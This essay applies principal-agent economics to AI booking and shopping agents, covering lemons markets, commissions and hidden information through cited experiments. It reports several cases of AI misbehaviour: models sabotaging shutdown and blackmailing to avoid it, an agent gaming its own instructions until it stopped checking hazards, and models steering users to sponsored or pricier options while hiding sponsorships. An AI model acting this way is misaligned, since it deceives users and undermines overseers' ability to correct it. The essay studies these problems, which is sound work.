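OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra switched close to the predicted share, with average errors of 0.03 or less. Nemotron looked in none of 405 decisions just below the threshold and in 404 of 405 just above it. Anthropic's Fable 5 hardly responded, and looked in 97.9 per cent of the decisions in which looking lowered its score. It ranked the payoffs correctly every time Malenfant tested it, so it had not misunderstood them. In its explanations, it sometimes acknowledged the loss and gave priority to keeping the partner safe. Yet in the full game, without scripted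 partners, it looked 56 per cent of the time when looking carried no penalty and only 6 per cent when the penalty was 0.15.

The models gained nothing from the points. The prompt assigned them a payoff, and some of them followed it as they might follow any other instruction. A user could make use of this by stating trade-offs in numbers, such as £20 for each hour of delay, but an agent that ignored those numbers would lose nothing.

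Malenfant also found a clear case of the reward gap. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 repeatedly revised its own instructions based on its scores, and the team's success rate rose from 22 to 100 per cent. But the agents went from looking for hazards 51 per cent of the time to 0.3 per cent. The revised instructions relied on a pattern in that version of the game, where the option that looked most valuable was always the dangerous one. Removing the pattern cut success to 12.5 per cent, and reversing it cut success to zero. A provider that rewards right tickets could likewise end up with an agent that has learned which tickets are usually right and no longer checks.

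Money does influence an AI system's provider. In *From Social Brains to Agent Societies*, Phelps describes blockchain projects that pay for good work by AI agents and confiscate deposits for bad work, but he concedes that most of these rewards and penalties currently fall on whoever operates or designs the agent.

Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, offer a version of the standard model that suits such an operator. The agent secretly chooses which language model to use and how many tokens (the units of text a model processes) to spend on the task. Each extra token improves the work less than the one before, and the agent switches models once its share of the reward passes a threshold. Sreenivas and Larson fitted the model to the performance of open models on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. In their simulations, a principal and an agent that both learned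 by trial and error ended up close to the predicted contract.

Better models and longer searches cost money, so a provider that charges a flat monthly fee has a reason to economise on both. This is true even if the AI agent itself has no reason to shirk. Hadfield and Koh note that AI agents, unlike most people, have no inherent dislike of work, and that designers can in principle set their rewards to prevent shirking.

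### What the principal cannot see

AI agents meet this premise most easily. Rauba and colleagues point out that an agent reads material its principal never sees, that its parameters are very hard to interpret, and that the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced its choice.

Unlike a travel agent, though, software can record every page it opens and every button it presses, so hidden action might be a temporary technical problem. Rauba and colleagues reply that even a complete record of a model's internal computation might not reveal its purpose, and that checking a record takes time. The second point is stronger because better tools for reading models could weaken the first, while a user who spends longer checking the log than the booking would have taken still saves no time by delegating.

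Rauba and colleagues also say that private information does no harm in itself when the agent shares the principal's goals and reports truthfully. This is too optimistic about an agent that is honest but unreliable. If the agent misses a baggage rule and sincerely reports that the fare includes a suitcase, the user is no better able to spot the mistake than if the agent had lied.

It is also harder to establish what an AI agent knows than what a human agent knows. Kolt notes that the law requires human agents to pass on important facts they know or should know, but that researchers still cannot reliably determine what an AI agent "knows".

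### Refusing the job

An AI agent has no better alternative use for its time, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield remark that people do not think of machines as bargaining over their reward functions the way humans bargain over contract terms.

AI agents do refuse some requests. In another of Phelps and Ranson's experiments, the customer wanted to rent a Nazi propaganda film but would settle for a romantic comedy, and the prompt told the models to follow OpenAI's ethical guidelines. Both models chose the comedy every time. They refused on principle, and no price would have made them agree. In the standard model, by contrast, an agent refuses because the terms are too poor, and the principal can get her to accept by improving them.

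Hadfield and Koh mention that, in safety tests, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down, and Anthropic's Claude tended to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down. These systems resisted being stopped, which is different from declining to start. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield speculate that people might one day have to "buy out" a very capable system before it would accept a new reward function, in which case something like a participation constraint would apply to the system itself.

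For now, the participation constraint applies to the provider, which can turn customers away and needs fees that cover its computing costs. The provider accepts bookings in bulk when it releases the agent to the public, whereas a travel agent would accept them one at a time. Rauba and colleagues admit that "contract" is ill-defined for AI systems, and suggest treating public release as the start of the contract. A model that hides its true aims before release is then a case of adverse selection, and a released model that withholds information from its user is a case of moral hazard.

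### Three explanations for one wrong booking

Kolt thinks incentives often address the wrong problem in AI agents, because an AI agent may lack competence where a human agent would lack motivation. An agent may also be competent and willing but misunderstand the request. Incompetence, lack of motivation and misunderstanding could each explain the same ticket.

Suppose that on Monday 7 December a user asks for a seat to Lisbon "next Friday", meaning the 18th, for under £150. The agent books a seat on the 11th for £142. The cheapest seat on the 18th costs £163.

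- *Error.* The agent meant to check the 18th but selected the wrong square in the airline's calendar.
- *Misread instruction.* It took "next Friday" to mean the first Friday to come, and booked what it thought the user wanted.
- *Different aim.* Its training rewarded completed bookings within budget. Nothing on the 18th qualified, so it booked a day that did.

The conflict between agent and user that the standard model describes arises only when the AI system's aim differs from the user's. A clearer request would prevent a misreading but would not change the system's aim, which the provider would have to correct in training. An error may still result from a hidden action by the provider, if it ran a weaker model to save money.

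The ticket itself cannot settle the matter, but repeated trials with small changes could:

| Test | Error | Misread instruction | Different aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the request | Usually gets the date right | Books the 11th nearly every time | Books the 11th nearly every time |
| Write "18 December" instead of "next Friday" | Errs about as often as before | Gets the date right | Still books the 11th |
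| Swap the fares, so that only the 18th is within budget | Errs about as often as before | Still tries to book the 11th | Books the 18th |
| Ask separately which date the user meant | Answers the 18th | Answers the 11th | Answers the 18th |

The last two tests resemble Malenfant's, which changed the payoffs and checked separately whether the models understood them. Phelps and Ranson's method suggests another test, which is to vary whether the agent expects the user to see its explanation. If the agent books the wrong day only when it expects the explanation to stay hidden, it is more likely to have a different aim, because slips and misreadings should not depend on whether the user will see the explanation.

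Consistent mistakes alone do little to show that an AI agent has an aim of its own, since an agent that cannot operate one airline's calendar will fail the same way every time without having one. Consistency matters more for the market as a whole. Hadfield and Koh explain that AI agents' mistakes need not distort prices in a large market if they are independent and average out to zero. Systematic mistakes, such as a bias towards one marketplace or a habit of showing more expensive flights to richer users, can distort them.

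A provider can rerun an AI agent on the same request as often as it likes, which is impossible with a human travel agent. A user who sees only one outcome, such as a ticket for the wrong day, can do little more than ask the agent what happened, and its answer may not be the real reason.

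## What the user cannot see about the agent

Hidden information affects users both when they choose an AI agent and when they try to work out why it picked a particular flight. The best-known analysis of hidden quality is about used cars.

### Why bad agents can drive out good ones

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) argues that a car loses so much of its value as soon as it leaves the showroom because owners learn things about their cars that buyers can't see. Someone who has driven a car for a year has a good idea whether it is a lemon (a defective car). Buyers can't tell, so good cars and lemons must sell at the same price. Owners of lemons are happy to sell at that price, but it is too low for owners of good cars, who tend to keep them. Buyers then expect mostly lemons and offer less.

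In the worst case the market disappears. Suppose used cars are worth anything from nothing to £2,000 to their owners, spread evenly over that range, and each car is worth half as much again to a buyer. Every car ought to change hands. But at a price of £1,000, only people whose cars are worth less than £1,000 to them will sell. The average car on offer is worth £500 to its owner and £750 to a buyer, so nobody pays £1,000. If the price drops to £750, the better cars leave and the average falls again. At any price $p$, the average car on offer is worth

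$$\frac{3}{2} \times \frac{p}{2} = \frac{3}{4}p$$

to a buyer. This is always less than $p$, so no car sells at any price.

A version with only two qualities, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences set out in *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), is easier to apply to AI agents. Let $\lambda$ be the share of agents that are careless. A booking by a careful agent is worth $w_H$ to the user and costs the provider $v_H$, and a booking by a careless one is worth only $w_L$. Users who can't tell them apart will pay no more than the average value, so careful agents leave the market when

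$$v_H > \lambda w_L + (1 - \lambda) w_H$$

In the Lisbon example, an agent that errs once in 25 bookings is worth £29 a booking to the user, and one that errs once in five is worth £5. Suppose a careful booking costs the provider £18 in computing and human checks, and a careless one costs £1. If half the agents are careless and users can't tell which, they will pay at most the average value of £17 a booking. Careful providers can't cover their £18 cost, so they withdraw, and after that nobody pays more than £5.

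Akerlof pointed out that the cost of dishonesty includes both the money that cheated buyers lose and the honest business that dishonesty drives out. Here each careful booking would have created £11 of value for the user and provider to share.

The collapse can be avoided if only a quarter of the agents are careless, because the average booking is then worth £23 and careful providers can stay. But Akerlof's sellers could not change the cars they owned, whereas a provider can swap its agent's model without changing the advertisement, as Mittal (2026) observes in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*. A careful provider charging £23 could switch to the cheap model, save £17 a booking and, if users never found out, lose no customers. Every careful provider has the same incentive, so quality can fall even in a market that started with very few careless agents.

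Mittal considers AI agents that hire other AI agents from public directories that list what each agent does but not how often it does it correctly. Asking an agent about its abilities doesn't help, because a language model can give a confident but wrong answer. Errors also compound when agents work in a chain. If three agents are each right 85 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, the final result is right only about 61 per cent of the time. Mittal presents no new measurements, and the argument applies only where an agent's fee doesn't depend on its track record.

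### Guarantees, tests and published scores

Markets for used cars do exist, and Akerlof credited this kind of survival to institutions such as guarantees, brand names and licences.

A guarantee works well in the Lisbon example. Suppose a provider promises £150 for every wrong booking. A careful provider expects to pay out £6 a booking, for a total cost of £24, while a careless one expects to pay out £30, for a total cost of £31. At a fee of £28, the careful provider makes £4 a booking, and the careless one would lose £3 by copying the offer. The guarantee also makes secretly switching to the cheap model unprofitable, since the switch saves £17 in running costs but adds £24 in compensation. Economists call such an offer a signal. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains that signalling can succeed only if the signal is sufficiently more costly for those with something to hide.

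The uninformed side can also act first, by *screening*. Insurers let customers sort themselves by risk by offering one policy with full cover and another with a lower premium and a deductible. A company that needs flights could offer providers a choice between £3 a booking with no penalty for errors and £28 a booking with a £150 penalty for each error. On the same costs, a careless provider would choose the £3 contract and a careful one the £28 contract.

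In Mittal's form of screening, the user gives the agent a test task to which they already know the answer. A traveller might ask it for the best fare on a route they checked that morning. But a good result is little evidence of how the agent will perform next month if the provider changes the model.

Providers could also publish how accurate their agents are. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how people use such information. For each of a series of judgements, such as whether a hotel review was deceptive, participants could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems, some of which were lemons. Without information about the systems, they delegated too little when lemons were rare and too much when lemons were common, and they learned only slightly from experience. Buyers in Akerlof's market protect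 themselves by offering less, but these participants' behaviour suggests that bad agents could keep their customers for some time.

An accuracy score helped participants avoid low-quality systems, or lemons, even though it covered only part of what made a system good. The benefit was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons, but it shrank when most of the systems were lemons. Participants given full information avoided the lemons but still delegated too little. They handed only about 58 per cent of their decisions to systems that were right 90 per cent of the time, and so earned about 20 per cent less than they could have by delegating everything.

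Brand names let disappointed customers retaliate by buying elsewhere next time. Meta and OpenAI have a lot to lose if Muse or Dots gets a bad reputation. (Akerlof also warned that such institutions can concentrate power.) But users can retaliate or invoke a guarantee only if they recognise a bad result. A driver discovers a lemon when it breaks down, and a traveller notices a ticket to the wrong city, but someone who pays £142 when a £130 fare was available may never find out.

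### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is the best evidence so far on whether people notice that their agent is worse than someone else's. In December 2025, the company set up a week-long marketplace in which 69 employees at its San Francisco office, each with a $100 budget, traded their belongings through Claude agents. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's Slack without consulting anyone.

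Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only one of the four markets, an all-Opus one, was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the participants then met to hand over the goods. Participants didn't know which market was real or how the four differed until they had answered a survey.

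The table compares Opus with Haiku. The $p$-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku | $p$-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per participant | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
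| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

These are meaningful sums in a market where the median price was $12. Anthropic also compared 44 items that an Opus agent sold in one mixed market and a Haiku agent sold in the other, and Opus got $3.64 more on average. In one case, the same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was. The average participant made between five and six deals per market, so a weaker agent cost its user somewhat over $10, and the user also missed about two deals.

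Participants could not make up for a weak model by telling it to bargain hard. Buyers who asked for aggressive tactics paid no less. Sellers who asked for them got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because their asking prices were higher.

Hardly any of this showed in the survey. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants gave deals by Opus agents an average of 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents might not realise they are worse off.

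The evidence for this is suggestive. A deal can be fair without being the best available, so $38 for a broken bike may have seemed reasonable to a seller who could have got $65. The rankings are a better test, because participants saw their results from all four markets before ranking them. But with only 28 people, a split of 17 to 11 is consistent with both indifference and a real preference for Opus. Still, users outside an experiment see only one result, so they should find a weak agent even harder to spot.

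The participants were volunteers who worked for the company, traded with colleagues and were probably unusually willing to trust an AI system. Anthropic was testing its own models, and it benefits commercially if people believe its better model gets better deals. Random assignment means that the choice of volunteers cannot explain why Opus did better than Haiku, but the gap could be quite different among strangers. The price estimates cover only completed deals, and Anthropic acknowledges that they may be too high if Opus agents were better at finding promising trades.

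Forty-six per cent of participants said they would pay for a service like this. But if they can't tell Opus from Haiku, they have little reason to pay more for Opus, and a provider that charges everyone the same has a reason to give them Haiku.

### What AI agents buy

Even a user who knew that an agent was competent would not know what it tends to buy. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) studied this in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, using a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and badges, and asked each AI agent to choose a good product for a typical person.

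Agents built on different models bought different products. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45 per cent of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25 per cent of the time. Some brands of stapler never sold. These differences don't show that any agent chose badly, since the request had no single right answer. The effect of position is harder to defend, because being in the top row doesn't make a product better.

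Allouah and colleagues measured these effects with a standard model of choice. It gives each product $j$ an attractiveness score $U_j$, and the probability that the agent picks that product is

$$P(j) = \frac{e^{U_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{8} e^{U_k}}$$

For Claude Sonnet 4, a place in the top row added 1.224 to the score, which fell by 1.623 times the logarithm of the price. The top row therefore made up for a price $e^{1.224/1.623} \approx 2.1$ times as high, so this agent was about as likely to buy a $42 lamp in the top row as the same lamp for $20 in the bottom row. The equivalent price ratio was 1.9 for GPT-4.1 and 1.17 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models also preferred different columns.

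Badges also affected which products the agents chose. For a product with a 10 per cent chance of selection, a "Sponsored" label reduced that chance to about 8 or 9 per cent. An "Overall Pick" label from the shop raised it to 20 per cent with GPT-4.1, 24 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4 and 43 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. When a second AI system reworded one seller's product description, sales of most products did not measurably increase, but GPT-4.1 became 21.8 percentage points more likely to buy one mousepad.

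Some tests did have a right answer. When one product was slightly cheaper than seven otherwise identical ones, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9 per cent of the time. According to Columbia Business School, some models treated small differences in price or rating as insignificant or as display errors. Larger differences led to fewer mistakes, and newer models generally made fewer than older ones.

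A user would struggle to discover most of this from their own purchases. An agent can give sensible reasons for buying the lamp in the top row, and the effect of position appears only when someone shuffles the page and repeats the request many times. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. Adding that the user was price-sensitive made them respond much more strongly to price and less to the "Overall Pick" badge, but position usually still had some effect.

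The biases can also change without warning. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the agent's preference moved from the bottom row to the top, and some products gained sales at the expense of others even though the products themselves had not changed. This is a mild version of Mittal's swapped model, except that no one was trying to save money or deceive anyone.

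The latest version of *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, a poster by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, adds Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The models still differ in what they buy and which positions they favour, but they still avoid sponsored products, and demand may still concentrate on a few sellers. Neither version compares the agents with human shoppers, who also favour products near the top of a page, so the results do not show that delegating makes a shopper worse off.

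### Dearer flights for richer users

The agents in the mock shop had no information about the person they were buying for, but a personal agent may have access to its user's emails, calendar and bank statements. Its choices can then depend on information the user never meant it to consider. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay et al., 2026) tested whether agents recommend more expensive options to people who seem rich.

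The study included about 325,000 trials with 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family. Each model served 32 invented users, who differed in their finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Each trait had two levels, and the users covered every combination, so each of the 16 richer users had a poorer counterpart who was otherwise identical.

In a typical trial, the user asked for a flight from Denver to Chicago. The agent could look up the user's profile, and it had to search a fixed list of 200 flights costing between $91 and $883 and recommend five. Other trials involved health insurance and doctoral programmes in computer science. The prices were the same for everyone, so a difference between users could come only from the agent's selection. Priyanshu and colleagues measured it as

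$$\Delta = \bar{P}_{\text{rich}} - \bar{P}_{\text{poor}}$$

where $\bar{P}$ is the average price of the recommended options.

Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to richer users in every domain where they gave enough valid answers. The table shows the gap for five models, averaged over several kinds of request. The last two columns show the results when the agent could not look up one part of the profile.

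| Model | Flights | Insurance, per month | Insurance, finances blocked | Insurance, employment blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | −$9 | $317 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 | −$3 | $246 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 | −$1 | $210 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 | −$14 | $171 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 | −$7 | $77 |

Blocking financial data almost eliminated the gap, but blocking employment data widened it for all five of these models. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that the agents gave more weight to the financial information they still had. Blocking employment data does not always widen the gap (GPT-5-mini's insurance gap fell from $124 to $105), but hiding data that only correlates with wealth is no substitute for hiding the financial data itself.

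Hiding the financial part of a profile may not be enough if the agent can read the user's emails. In some trials the agent had no profile and could open only the user's emails, such as a tax notice mentioning $847,000 in capital gains or one mentioning $31,400 in wages. With access to the full inbox, the flight gap averaged about a third of its size with the profile. Limiting the agent to two emails widened the gap for some models. For Claude Opus 4.8, the gap was $248 after two emails and $59 with the whole inbox. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same pattern. When it could open only two emails, it nearly always chose the two about money, so no other emails weakened the impression of wealth.

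Agents can read financial data without acting on it. GPT-5-nano looked up the user's finances in 87 per cent of trials, but its flight gap was only $13.

### Disloyalty or reasonable personalisation

Priyanshu and colleagues call this behaviour "adversarial delegation", because the personal information that makes an agent useful also lets it act against its user. The name is too strong for an ordinary request. Suppose a non-stop flight costs $220, and a flight with a connection costs $140 and takes two hours longer. The non-stop flight is worth the extra $80 to anyone who values an hour at more than $40. A loyal agent would recommend it to a traveller who values an hour at $60 and recommend the connection to one who values an hour at $15. If the agent doesn't know how much a traveller values their time, the traveller's wealth is a reasonable clue. A richer user would then pay $80 more than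 a poorer one, and both would get the flight that suits them.

Priyanshu and colleagues accept that the gap alone does not show that anyone is worse off, but they find it telling that the effect is lopsided. Compared with agents that had no personal information, agents that had it recommended flights costing $85 more to richer users and $51 less to poorer ones. When users expressed no preference about price, nearly all the change was an increase for richer users. This looks like upselling, but it could also happen if the agents' usual recommendations already suit someone on a tight budget and so need little change for poorer users.

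A separate objection concerns privacy. Someone who lets an agent sort their inbox has not obviously agreed to let an email about their pension affect which flights they see. Priyanshu and colleagues argue that this misuses the information even if the user likes the flight.

A request for the cheapest flight is a much cleaner test of loyalty. The user has said how to rank the options, so their wealth and the value of their time no longer matter, and two users who make this request should get the same recommendations. Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to richer users and $128 to poorer users, a difference of $208 between the groups. Even a perfectly obedient agent would average more than the lowest fare, $91, because it has to recommend five flights, but it would give both groups the same average.

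Priyanshu and colleagues report this comparison for two other models, and both did far better. The gap was $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8, even though Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest flight gap of any model when averaged over all kinds of requests. Asking for the cheapest option therefore removes most of the steering in these two models. The model that failed badly is the oldest of the three Google models in the study.

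Even this failure may be a misread instruction rather than disloyalty. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that an agent may take "cheapest" to mean the cheapest flight that someone with this much money would be happy with. If so, a more precise request should correct it. When users asked for a flight under $200, the gap fell to nearly zero for most of the capable models, although not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the price limit also restricts how far an agent can steer users. The flights it allows cost between $91 and $200, so an agent that obeys it cannot produce a gap of more than $109. Asking for the five lowest fares on the list, however uncomfortable the flights, would be a better test because it leaves nothing to interpret.

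The experiment probably exaggerates the gap most people would face. Its users were either wealthy or struggling, and they could not reply to the agent's suggestions. It also left out some real pressures, such as airlines paying agents to recommend expensive seats.

The user is unlikely to notice the problem, whether it comes from disloyalty or a misreading. Even when richer users had asked for the cheapest flight, the agents seldom mentioned that a cheaper one was available or that the user's apparent wealth had affected the choice. A traveller told "I chose business class because you can afford it" could object at once. Without that explanation, the traveller can repeat the request with an agent that has no access to their profile or inbox and compare the results.

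## When the agent also serves its provider or an advertiser

Agents can steer users towards more expensive flights even when nobody pays for it. But airlines and providers both have an obvious reason to agree to payment for it. An agent that books flights under such a deal works for both the user and somebody else.

### Several principals, one agent

Economists call this situation *common agency*. In *Common Agency* (1986), Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston analysed an agent whose action matters to several principals, each of whom independently offers the agent a reward.

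In the standard model, only the travel agent's own wishes compete with the traveller's. A bonus from the traveller doesn't change how much she dislikes reading baggage rules, but a rival principal can respond to it with a bigger bonus. If the traveller offers £20 for the best flight, an airline can offer £30 for its own, and a second airline £35. Bernheim and Whinston showed that principals who compete like this pay no more in total than is needed to get the action the agent takes. But that action is efficient only if being unable to observe the agent's actions would have cost the principals nothing had they worked together.

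Users of AI agents are at a disadvantage in this contest because most of them don't offer payments that depend on what the agent chooses. Someone on a $20 monthly plan pays the same whichever flight the agent books, so a commission may be the only payment that varies with the choice.

Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the term "shadow principals" for parties, such as providers and advertisers, whose interests an agent serves alongside the user's. They worry that these parties can shape an agent's objective undetected while users believe they alone control it. They also think advertisers may move money from websites to AI development as agents take over the browsing people used to do.

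An airline that wants to influence a human travel agent has to persuade or pay her. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, explains that there are more ways to influence an AI agent. One company trains the model, another may host it, and a third may give it hidden instructions and connect it to tools, such as a flight search. The user only writes the request. Anyone else involved could favour an airline, and the user can neither see nor change what they have done.

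The product built around a model can strongly affect how often an agent favours its provider. *The Quiet Bundling* reports an experiment in which coding agents had to add an AI feature to a program, using a software kit from a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI. Claude Opus 4.6, running inside Anthropic's product Claude Code, chose Anthropic's kit more than 80 per cent of the time. OpenAI's Codex chose OpenAI's kit essentially every time. When the prompt described the rival's kit as faster and better documented, Codex mostly switched, but Claude Code still chose Anthropic's in 88 per cent of runs. Without Claude Code, the same Claude model chose Anthropic's kit 22 per cent of the time, and 16 per cent when the prompt praised OpenAI's.

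The experimenters attribute the difference to a note in Claude Code about when to use Anthropic's kit, which the model treated as a reason to prefer that kit. Nobody paid a commission, and the default could suit a Claude Code user, who may well have an Anthropic account already. That defence is weaker when the prompt states that the other kit is better.

### A commission of £30

Suppose flight A is worth £20 more to the user than flight B, but airline B pays the provider a £30 commission on each booking and airline A pays nothing. Let $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight the agent puts on the user's interests, with $1-\lambda$ on the commission. The agent picks B when

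$$30(1-\lambda) > 20\lambda$$

which means whenever $\lambda$ is below 0.6. An agent can therefore care more about the user than about the commission and still book the worse flight.

Since the £30 goes to the provider, $\lambda$ describes how the provider has trained and instructed the agent, whether or not the provider meant to set that weight.

If the commission is $k$ and the user's loss is $d$, the threshold is $k/(k+d)$, so airline B can win over a more loyal agent by paying a higher commission. Even when $\lambda$ is 0.8, a commission above £80 is enough. Airline A can also offer a commission, and when $\lambda$ is 0.5, it keeps the booking by paying slightly more than £10. A loyal agent would have sent it the same customer without a commission.

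The table compares several arrangements when $\lambda$ is 0.5 and each booking costs the provider £5 to run. It shows the user's gain relative to getting flight B from a free agent.

| Arrangement | Flight | User's gain | Provider's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden commission, free agent | B | £0 | £25 |
| Disclosed commission, and the user switches to A | A | £20 | −£5 |
| No commissions, £5 fee from the user | A | £15 | £0 |
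| Hidden commission and a £5 fee | B | −£5 | £30 |
| Commission, with £25 of it passed on to the user | B | £25 | £0 |

Disclosure helps only if the user can act on it. An approval screen that shows flight B and discloses the £30 commission still leaves out flight A. Searching without an agent would take £40 worth of the user's time to recover £20. If consulting a second agent takes £5 worth of attention and would reliably find flight A, it is worth doing when the chance that the commission changed the first agent's choice is above one in four.

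A ban on commissions makes the agent choose A at any $\lambda$ above zero. The provider then has to recover its £5 some other way, or spend less on the agent. A ban on commissions also doesn't cover the provider's own products. A provider that owned a travel company and made £30 on each sale of flight B would have the same reason to recommend it.

A flat fee is the same for both flights, so it doesn't affect which one the agent chooses. It helps only if it replaces the commission. But the user won't pay enough to make up for the £30 the provider would give up, because flight A is worth only £20 more to them.

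In the last row, the user does better with the worse flight because their share of the airline's commission more than makes up for the difference. This is the best case for commissions, and it assumes that the provider gives the user nearly all of the money and that the airline doesn't raise fares to recover the £30.

### Brokers paid by sellers

Human brokers have long worked on commission. Roman Inderst and Marco Ottaviani's *How (Not) to Pay for Advice* (2012) explains why customers might accept this. In its model, a broker has to make an effort to learn which financial product suits a customer. Wary customers know that the broker earns a commission and follow the advice only if it is likely to be good, so the broker has to find out what suits them to make a sale. Naive customers assume that the advice is unbiased, and sellers exploit them by charging high prices and paying brokers high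 commissions. Making brokers disclose their commissions can protect naive customers. Banning or capping commissions can backfire because it gives the broker less reason to find out what suits each customer.

Inderst and Ottaviani also point out, in *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks* (2012), that commissions make an adviser responsive to sellers' costs. Suppose airline B can offer the agent a £30 commission because its seats would otherwise fly empty and cost £30 less to provide. The user loses £20 by taking flight B, but the booking saves £30, leaving everyone together £10 better off. However, airline B could get the same result by cutting its fare by £30. The user would then choose flight B without steering and keep the £30.

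According to Cheong and colleagues, American agency law forbids a human agent to take undisclosed commissions and requires an agent who serves several principals to get informed consent from all of them. An agent who breaks these rules may have to give up the profit. With an AI agent, any such penalty would have to fall on the provider.

Each broker also decides for herself how much a commission will influence her, whereas an AI agent's provider can set that influence for every user at once by adding a sentence to the agent's hidden instructions.

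### Sponsored flights

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, measured the effect of such a sentence. They had 23 models act as a flight-booking assistant for a company that earns commissions from some airlines. The hidden instructions encouraged but did not require the model to favour those airlines. In the main test, the model had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored flight cost almost twice as much as the other. They chose the sponsors at random in each trial so that a model's preference for particular airlines would not distort the results, and ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user.

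Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. In a separate test, the user asked to book with a particular unsponsored airline. Wu and colleagues recorded whether the model brought up a sponsored alternative and, if so, whether it hid the sponsorship. The table shows results for five models, and its last column gives the ranges across types of user and reasoning settings.

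| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight | Hid the sponsorship after raising a sponsored alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 35–38% |
| Qwen3 Next | 70% | 61–76% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 65–74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 95–100% |

Models that steer users less are evidently not always more open about sponsorship. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended the sponsored flight least often of the five models but hardly ever disclosed a sponsorship. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight from any model, so a user who checked every fact in the reply would have found no errors.

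The researchers also told the models to act only in the customer's interests. Many models then recommended the sponsored flight less often, though often still at rates well above zero. Claude Opus 4.5 without extended reasoning recommended it much less often, but this also happened when it was told to serve only the company. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often when told to put the customer first, often more than 90 per cent of the time.

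In another test, a user in financial trouble asked for advice, and the hidden instructions told the model to promote payday lenders only when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Nine of the ten models promoted the lenders in at least 60 per cent of trials, while the tenth, Claude Opus 4.5, almost never did.

View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* argues that the models were following instructions, that the experiment is no evidence that ChatGPT or its rivals steer real users, and that the test wrongly treats the cheapest flight as the best one, since a richer traveller might pay more for a better airline. The point about real users is right, because Wu and colleagues showed how easily a company could steer its customers, not that any company does. But following instructions cannot explain why GPT-5.1 favoured sponsors even when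 it was told to serve only the customer. And because the sponsors were chosen at random, a preference for better airlines cannot explain why models favoured whichever airline was paying.

The weight $\lambda$ describes these models only loosely. An agent with a fixed $\lambda$ would switch to the sponsored flight once the commission was large enough. Wu and colleagues varied the commission between 1 and 20 per cent of the fare and the user's wealth between $400 and $200,000. Most models' choices varied somewhat with the user's wealth, but less consistently with the size of the commission. Much of the tendency to choose the sponsored flight seems to have come from the mere mention of a sponsor. However, some models already chose that flight so often that a higher commission could hardly have raised the rate.

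*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on ten open models, which recommended the sponsored flight 46.9 per cent of the time on average. GPT-4o did so in 45 per cent of trials, compared with about 71 per cent implied by the original results, perhaps because OpenAI had updated the model in between. The first attempt at the replication gave a rate of just 4.7 per cent because the output limit was too low for the model that graded the answers. The replication supports the general finding, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

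### Advertisers that pay the shop

An advertiser can also influence an agent without any deal with its provider. Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built nine mock marketplaces for *CAVEAT* and sent agents to buy products for users. Each of the 52 tasks had exactly one best product under the user's stated criteria. One version of each marketplace favoured other products through eight common sales techniques, including paid placement, biased ranking and charges that appear late in the purchase. The other version had the same products and prices but used none of these techniques.

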